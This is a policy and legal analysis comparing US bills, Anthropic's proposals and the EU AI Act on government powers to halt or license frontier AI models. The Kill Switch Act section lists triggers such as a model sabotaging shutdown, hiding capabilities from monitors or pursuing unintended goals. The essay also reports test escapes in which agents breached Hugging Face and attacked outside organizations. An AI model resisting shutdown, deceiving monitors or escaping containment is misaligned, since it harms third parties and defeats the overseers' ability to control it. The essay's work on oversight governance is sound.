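Officials would still have a reason to prefer section 8, which prevents judges from considering the merits for up to 45 days and carries heavy penalties. A violation can cost $10 million a day. A person who willfully violates an order, or induces someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. When the government sues to enforce a final order, the defendant cannot argue that the order is invalid, so a company that thinks an order is unlawful has to challenge it separately and obey it in the meantime.

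### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a shorter bill with a different trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds:

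- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend;
- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

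Only one of the four requires any harm. The last is especially broad, because AI systems often pursue a goal somewhat different from the one their operators intended. The bill gives examples, such as a model that disobeys instructions in a setting involving critical infrastructure, but does not limit the definition to them. It restrains the Secretary by requiring that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

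Although its threshold is lower, the bill would not let the Secretary prevent a first incident. Finding a way around a model's safeguards, the reported basis of the June order, would probably not qualify, because the model itself would have done none of the things the bill lists. The bill addresses harmful behavior by models, and it covers human misuse poorly until that misuse has caused deaths or large financial losses.

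#### Which companies and models it reaches

The bill applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new company with a powerful model and few sales would be exempt. Section 8, by contrast, has no revenue test and applies to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold.

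The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary updates the definitions of both the companies and the technology every year and can broaden or narrow them. This approach adapts better to new methods, but an official could extend the law to companies that Congress had left out.

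The bill lists four measures: stopping a model from producing answers, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the model down. The list does not mention training, but it is not exhaustive. Section 8 expressly covers development.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) connected the bill with a breach that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The printed bill carries a drafting date of July 13, before that disclosure, so the news probably did more to help the sponsors' case than to shape the text. The bill may not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents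 during structured testing. But the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of excluded test, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and an agent inside another company's systems has left any such environment. Congress could easily settle the question by stating that the bill covers escapes from tests.

#### Duration and appeal

An order under the Kill Switch Act has no end date. The bill contains no renewal process, no conditions for lifting an order and no duty to lift it once the danger has passed. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not decide in that time, the petition is denied and the order stands, whereas an order under section 8 eventually lapses if the official fails to decide on a hearing.

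At first, this bill gives the company better access to court than section 8 does. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review an order, and it doesn't have to wait for the Secretary's answer. A judge could therefore consider the merits in the first week, more than a month before that might be possible under section 8. After day 60, the company's access is worse than under section 8, because the order can continue indefinitely but the bill provides no further way to challenge it in court, even if the original danger has disappeared. Congress receives a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and again provides for no vote.

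#### The duty to be able to stop

The Kill Switch Act also addresses whether companies would be able to carry out an order, which section 8 largely does not. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to take each measure named in the bill. In writing those rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to an earlier version.

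After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the shutdown capability and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

The reporting deadline is too long for an emergency power. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident, so the first order could come two weeks late unless the Secretary learns of the incident some other way. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also allowed 15 days, but its sponsors cut this to 72 hours in the bill.

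### Arguments over the two designs

Moran argued for the Kill Switch Act in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article on Lieu's website, saying that "stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build." Lieu wants the government to have a "clear authority and process" for shutting down a rogue model. The Act gives the government that authority but sets out much less of a process than section 8 does.

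Businesses worry that an order could disable services they have built on a model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern within days, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June had already shown it was realistic. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses it with user notices and backup plans. Section 8 has neither, though an order under it can exempt particular users.

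The FRONTIER Act's supporters emphasize that it is narrow. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, called the bill targeted and praised its "meaningful emergency response authority." *Congress moves at tech pace* treats the same narrowness as a weakness, because the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report several kinds of incident that involve no harm, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it, but the Secretary could act under section 8 only if the incident also pointed to an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Kill Switch Act, loss of control would be enough for a shutdown.

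The figure of 50 casualties has also drawn criticism. In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Section 8 would not make officials wait for people to die, because the figure describes the size of a feared incident. But the section would not cover a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people, however certain the danger was. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses nearly the same definition to decide what developers must disclose, but a high threshold does less damage in a disclosure law than in one meant to stop an attack.

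Other objections concern the rest of the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the bill better than the June draft but objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a way to report violations also matters for section 8, because a developer's own staff may be the first to know that a model is dangerous.

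### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it was introduced, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, when Lieu was pressing Congress to pass it before the session ended.

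Either bill has less than a month to clear committee, pass both chambers and get the president's signature. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again.

The next versions may differ considerably, partly because of a dispute over state preemption, which has little to do with halting models. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override only weaker ones, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text a week later. Lieu, who will become chair of the House Democratic Caucus in January, has said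 he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Section 8 could therefore fail because of the preemption dispute even if most members supported the section itself.

Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, and Lieu plans to release another bill, on AI safety, testing and disclosure, before the end of December, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because detailed requirements could need revising as the technology changes. If he took that approach to a power to halt models, Congress would decide less in advance than it would under section 8.

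## Proposals to require approval before training or release

Under both House bills, the government has to act to stop a model. Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it. The developer therefore has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary has to show that it is dangerous.

Under a licensing law, Congress itself would prohibit the release of covered models by default, and an official would only grant exceptions. In that sense, refusing a license has more democratic legitimacy than issuing an emergency order. But a licensing official would rule on every frontier model, while an official with the power to halt models might use it once in several years. If the statute didn't set criteria for approval, Congress would be delegating all of those licensing decisions to the official.

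An early version of the idea appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some way of enforcing the standards. As one option, they considered requiring a license to deploy a frontier model, or even to develop one. They thought this would be excessive for models at the time but might become justified if models began to threaten public safety. Later proposals have kept the testing and reporting, but they often let developers release a model if the government does not act.

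### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to participate and, on request, hand over materials such as the system's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy such a system without meeting both requirements. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

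The bill sets no test that a model must pass before release. The program would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the developer could release the model immediately even if those risks were serious. PYMNTS, a business news site, overstated the bill's requirements when it reported that developers could not deploy their models until they met the program's criteria.

But the bill does not define "participate". An Energy Secretary could read it to mean finishing the tests before deployment, which would delay a model's release for as long as the tests took. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes, provides no new funding. The same commentary calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" even though it grants no formal power to regulate. Congress could clarify the bill by stating whether a developer must wait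 for the results, and for how long.

The bill would let officials gather evidence, but Congress would have to vote again before they could refuse a release. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days and then update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This approach is easier to defend democratically than an open-ended licensing power, but officials could not use it to stop a dangerous model within days.

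### Who may change the threshold

The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets an official raise its computing threshold by regulation, without a vote.

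The Hawley–Blumenthal rule makes elected members of Congress accountable for who the law covers. But the original threshold stays in force if Congress fails to act, and the bill includes no fast procedure for the vote. Like the FRONTIER Act, it could therefore miss dangerous models that developers had learned to train with less computing power. A bill could instead let the Secretary extend coverage immediately for a few months, after which the extension would lapse unless Congress approved it.

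Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no minimum company size, so it would cover a small laboratory that trained a large enough model. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less computing power over time and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, but the framework does not settle whether the agency could change them without Congress.

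### Anthropic's June framework

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that he wanted mandatory testing, which went further than the president's June 2 order on voluntary sharing. He compared frontier models to airplanes and his proposed regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

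An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic's framework works differently. Developers would test their own models for the four risks Amodei had named, publish the results, and regularly engage an independent evaluator to review their risk reports. The framework then offers lawmakers a range of enforcement options. In the main one, an agency could act on any of four violations:

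- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could also seek limits on models already in use. If the agency did nothing, the developer could release the model. The framework therefore combines mandatory testing with a power to halt deployment, and does not require a license.

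Another framework more openly treats the government's silence as permission. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate every frontier model before release, according to a review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. But the center could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the center missed its deadline. The review concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that the center had the capacity to do the evaluations. US drug law also sets a deadline for officials, but a drug stays off the market if they miss it.

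#### Who would judge the risk

Under Anthropic's framework, the legislature would set the list of risks, the size of company covered and the grounds for action. One suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, leaving the developer or the evaluator to judge whether a model was too dangerous. If both found the risk low and the evaluation was competent, an official who disagreed could not act. This would protect companies from a hostile administration, but the decision might rest with a private evaluator whom no voter or elected official had chosen, and US courts limit such arrangements.

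A second safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. If catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order stands unless the developer sues and wins. Anthropic offers these safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine, so its framework leaves the most important choice, who makes the final decision about a model, to them.

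The draft bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers in October would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's casualty or damage thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but under the framework's fourth violation the risk must be "significant" and need not be imminent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

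### Models that never leave the company

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that rules triggered by release miss the models a company uses only internally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has this gap because it defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Developers would have to supply information once they take steps to begin a training run, so officials could learn about an internal model, but they could not stop the company from using it. A license to release would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind the July breach of Hugging Face.

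Anthropic's June framework would have developers report on risky internal models, but it describes the government's blocking power as applying to deployment. On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if they present an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, because a regulator could otherwise hardly know what a company was doing with an unreleased model.

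Amodei's plan also includes a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from repeatedly improving themselves without human involvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

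The wait would begin automatically, without an official finding that a model was dangerous, and would expire after 60 days if the government did nothing. It would therefore work as a short ban that gave officials time to decide whether to use their blocking power. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last only 45 days.

A waiting period might not add much safety. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this small because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. The 126-day figure depends on the forecast's assumptions, but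 the reason for the small effect is plausible without them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown are needed and that the United States cannot achieve this alone because its lead over China is too short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

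A legislature could easily write the number of days into a statute, but it would find it harder to define in advance which models are "significantly" more capable. The plan's last principle, which would bar developers from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, presents the same difficulty. Unless Congress found workable definitions, the licensor would decide how fast the industry may advance, a larger power than deciding whether one product is safe.

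There is a practical argument for giving the licensor some discretion. Discussing Anthropic's own safety policy, Amodei says that under a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort can go to things that turn out to matter very little. His proposals also changed quickly. In June he asked for a power over deployment, and by November he wanted it to cover training as well, so a statute based on the June proposal would already have needed amending.

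### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is meant to control. Anthropic has an interest in the design of the rules because it would have to obey them. It would also have helped to write them, and it already follows some of them voluntarily. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the June proposals. The November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, according to Parekh. One morning's trading cannot show that investors expected the law to favor the company, though the proposal evidently did not alarm them.

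In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was in the lead. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he proposes a law that binds them all. The size test in the June framework also exempts start-ups, which weakens the charge that the rules would keep newcomers out. The waiting period could hurt the leader, since a rival may catch up while the leader's best model is unused.

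Anthropic's rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the September essay, which makes it less likely that the plan favors Anthropic alone, though it could still favor the established companies as a group. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of particular clauses than of anyone's motives. The October draft reportedly lets AI companies pay their own evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. If the agency could act only on an evaluator's finding, this would matter more than in an ordinary audit, because the developer would be paying the person who decides whether the government may intervene. The June framework had suggested remedies such as pooled funding and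 the random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

Government testing, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would avoid the problem of payment. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could also be faster than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. But a government that issues licenses can favor companies for political reasons, and has more opportunities to do so than an official who can halt a model only in an emergency. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would give developers expedited court review.

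### Prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward, and US courts are deeply suspicious of such restraints. If a model or its answers count as speech under the First Amendment, requiring a license to release the model may be a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online. It held that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore not binding, though it shows how judges may reason.

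The government could reply that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while nobody reads a model's weights. This argument is good for the weights but weaker for the model's answers, which people do read. An order that keeps a model offline blocks all of its answers, most of which would be harmless. The government's better argument is that the license depends on what the model can do, such as helping to build a weapon, not on the opinions it expresses.

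That distinction affects the procedure Congress would have to provide. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to bear the burden of proof there. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require this procedure for park event permits, because the permits did not depend on what people said. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue comes close to the *Freedman* procedure, but strict licensing does not. If judges applied *Freedman* to AI models, an official could no longer keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

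## The European Union's existing power to restrict a model

The European Union already has a law of the kind that Congress is considering. The European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in June 2024, more than three years after the first draft, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by restricting a model or having it withdrawn.

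The Act lets the Commission halt a model but does not set up a licensing system. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in July that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). But developers do the evaluation themselves and do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

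### How a model comes to pose a "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no numerical threshold for casualties or damage, so it covers much more than the FRONTIER Act's "catastrophic risk".

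*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a model can enter this category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, which it can do on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, such as test results and the number of business users.

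A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then try to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold is therefore a rule for who must notify, and the Commission applies a standard in disputed cases. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so it can act on a dangerous one without waiting for an amendment.

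### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's powers increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

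The Commission set out what access it can demand in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July. Access can extend to a model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can access, and the Commission may require the developer to turn off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. A developer that refuses such a request now risks a fine.

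The third step, Article 93, gives the Commission the power to take a model off the market. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is more severe, but the clause on these measures adds no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate". Parliament and the Council left most of the judgment about when to use them to the Commission, though EU law would still require it to give reasons and act proportionately, and a court might well read the clause as a last resort.

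Unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, Article 93 also sets no time limit on a restriction and does not require the Commission to renew it or report it to the legislature.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply, so the word "request" is misleading. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would risk a fine of $300 million, equal to 30 days of the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

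### How fast the Commission could act

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the AI Act does not always require that sequence. The Commission may, but does not have to, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure, and the clause on withdrawing a model does not require a prior evaluation.

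The main delay comes from the developer's right to respond. *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, gives developers the procedural rights set out in an earlier EU law on product safety checks. That law gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterward. If the developer then refuses to comply, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond before imposing a fine.

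The July regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. If a developer had obeyed every rule and still released a dangerous model, this condition would not be met, and the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

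A developer could challenge the legal basis for this route by arguing that only the legislature can create such an emergency power. The Act's articles on restricting models and fining developers do not mention interim measures. They authorize the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings. The Commission used that authority to adopt a regulation giving itself the emergency power. A committee of member states' representatives had to approve the regulation, but Parliament could not veto it.

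The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the governing regulation did not mention them. But Parliament and the Council have since written interim measures expressly into other laws, including the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, so it is harder to treat their absence from the AI Act as an oversight.

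The Commission can also move quickly under the Digital Services Act. On April 22, 2024, it threatened to suspend a program in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the program in the EU two days later, before the Commission issued any order. Most enforcement of the Act has been much slower. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms but fined none of them in the first year.

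The AI Office also has few people for this work. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission could lawfully demand a model's withdrawal within days, but it would probably need weeks in a first case unless the evidence was already clear. Its order would cover only the EU market, so people elsewhere could keep using the model.

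### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers concerned two incidents during testing. In one, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. In the other, according to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organizations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31, two days before it could compel them to answer.

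OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews reporting. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

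By then, about five months had passed since the incidents became public, whereas the US Commerce Department took three days to act against Fable 5. The comparison is partly unfair to the Commission because it was investigating past events, and nobody has reported that it considered an urgent withdrawal of either company's models.

#### Whether the Act covers tests at all

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, quotes Article 2(8) as saying that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The Commission's guidance page *Scope and objectives* supports this reading, stating that research and development before a model's release is not subject to the Act.

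The Commission has at least three possible replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the text of the Act published by Mishcon de Reya shows, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is acting in the real world. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its model to escape.

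A better reply is that some of the Act's duties begin before release. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer has to notify the Commission while it is still building a model with systemic risk. That duty would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission could therefore treat the escapes as evidence that a developer had failed to assess its risks properly, and Stanciuc reports that officials may take this view. The third reply is that the exemption covers only activity before release, so it would not apply if a company was testing a model that it had already released.

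Even if the Commission wins this argument, it cannot withdraw an unreleased model from the market, a gap similar to the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It would have to demand better containment instead, using its power to request measures that reduce a risk.

### What Parliament and the Council can still veto

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential" elements by a delegated act, but the legislature must decide the essential elements itself. In a 2012 case about sea border patrols, the Court of Justice held that essential elements include political choices that require weighing conflicting interests. The Court annulled rules that gave border guards powers over people at sea because the legislature had not made those choices itself.

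The 10²⁵ threshold is a non-essential element of the AI Act, which the Commission can raise or lower by delegated act, subject to Article 97. Parliament or the Council can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If the Commission proposed a lower threshold in January, the change could take effect in April, or in July after an extension. It could take effect sooner if both institutions said they would not object.

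Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation at any time. The US Congress used to write comparable vetoes into its laws, until the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. The EU delegation runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end.

The Commission can adapt the rule, but legislators keep a veto. This falls between the FRONTIER Act, which requires no vote to raise the threshold, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires a vote for any change. It seems a better compromise for a technology that changes quickly.

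However, the veto does not cover a decision to restrict a particular model. Article 290 concerns acts of general application, and Article 97 does not list the Article 93 power among those that Parliament or the Council can revoke. To end a restriction, they would have to amend the Act, which normally requires a proposal from the Commission. Parliament could also dismiss the entire Commission, but this takes a two-thirds majority of the votes cast and would be far out of proportion to one order.

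The legislature can amend the Act fairly quickly when the Commission wants it to. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on July 8, 2026. Eight months is fast for EU legislation but far too slow to reverse a mistaken halt before it does damage.

Voters therefore have a stronger link to the decision about which models the law covers than they would under the US bills, but a less direct link to the decision to halt a model. EU voters elect Parliament and, directly or indirectly, their national governments. Those governments nominate commissioners, Parliament approves the Commission as a whole, and the Commission directs the AI Office. The US Commerce Secretary answers to a president whom voters choose more directly. The EU's longer chain may make it harder for one leader to use the power against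 a company out of hostility, as a California judge found that the US government had done to Anthropic. It does not protect the Commission from outside pressure. After the Commission fined Google in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported.

### The limits on giving the power to an agency

EU law would limit the power more strictly if Parliament and the Council gave it to a separate agency. The rule comes from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidize imported scrap. An Italian steelmaker challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. The High Authority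 could not delegate discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body that had not received it under the treaty.

The Court applied the rule less strictly in *United Kingdom v. Parliament and Council* (C-270/12), its 2014 ruling on short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. After the financial crisis, the legislature let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban the practice in emergencies. Britain argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

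The Court disagreed because the legislature had set tight limits on the power. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to orderly markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had not adequately addressed it. It had to consult other bodies and consider whether a ban would do disproportionate harm to markets. Any ban would expire after three months unless ESMA renewed it. An agency could therefore exercise considerable judgment in an emergency, as long as the statute defined the emergency and courts could review the result.

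The AI Office can act despite *Meroni* because the office is part of the Commission. The rule would matter if the Commission tried to let its outside experts decide whether to withdraw a model, or if the EU created an independent AI agency to distance these decisions from politics. A clause allowing such an agency to withdraw a model whenever "necessary and appropriate" would probably be too vague to satisfy the rule. Even without creating an agency, Parliament and the Council could replace that wording in Article 93 with a defined trigger and a three-month expiry like the ones that limit ESMA.

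## Whether consent given in advance covers a later decision

The EU's AI Act lets officials halt a model that no legislator has ever discussed, and the two House bills would do the same. The usual defense of such a decision as democratic is an argument from prior consent:

1. The legislature has the authority to decide when the government may halt or permit an AI model.
2. In passing the statute, it chose the kinds of case that call for action and the measures an official may take.
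3. The official's later act falls within that choice.
4. The act therefore carries the legislature's authority.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a legislature can give an official authority that lasts until the official uses it. A homeowner who gives a neighbor a key for emergencies consents to some entries without knowing about them in advance. But the neighbor can't treat every visit as an emergency or keep using the key after the house is sold.

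### Whether a legislature may pass its authority on

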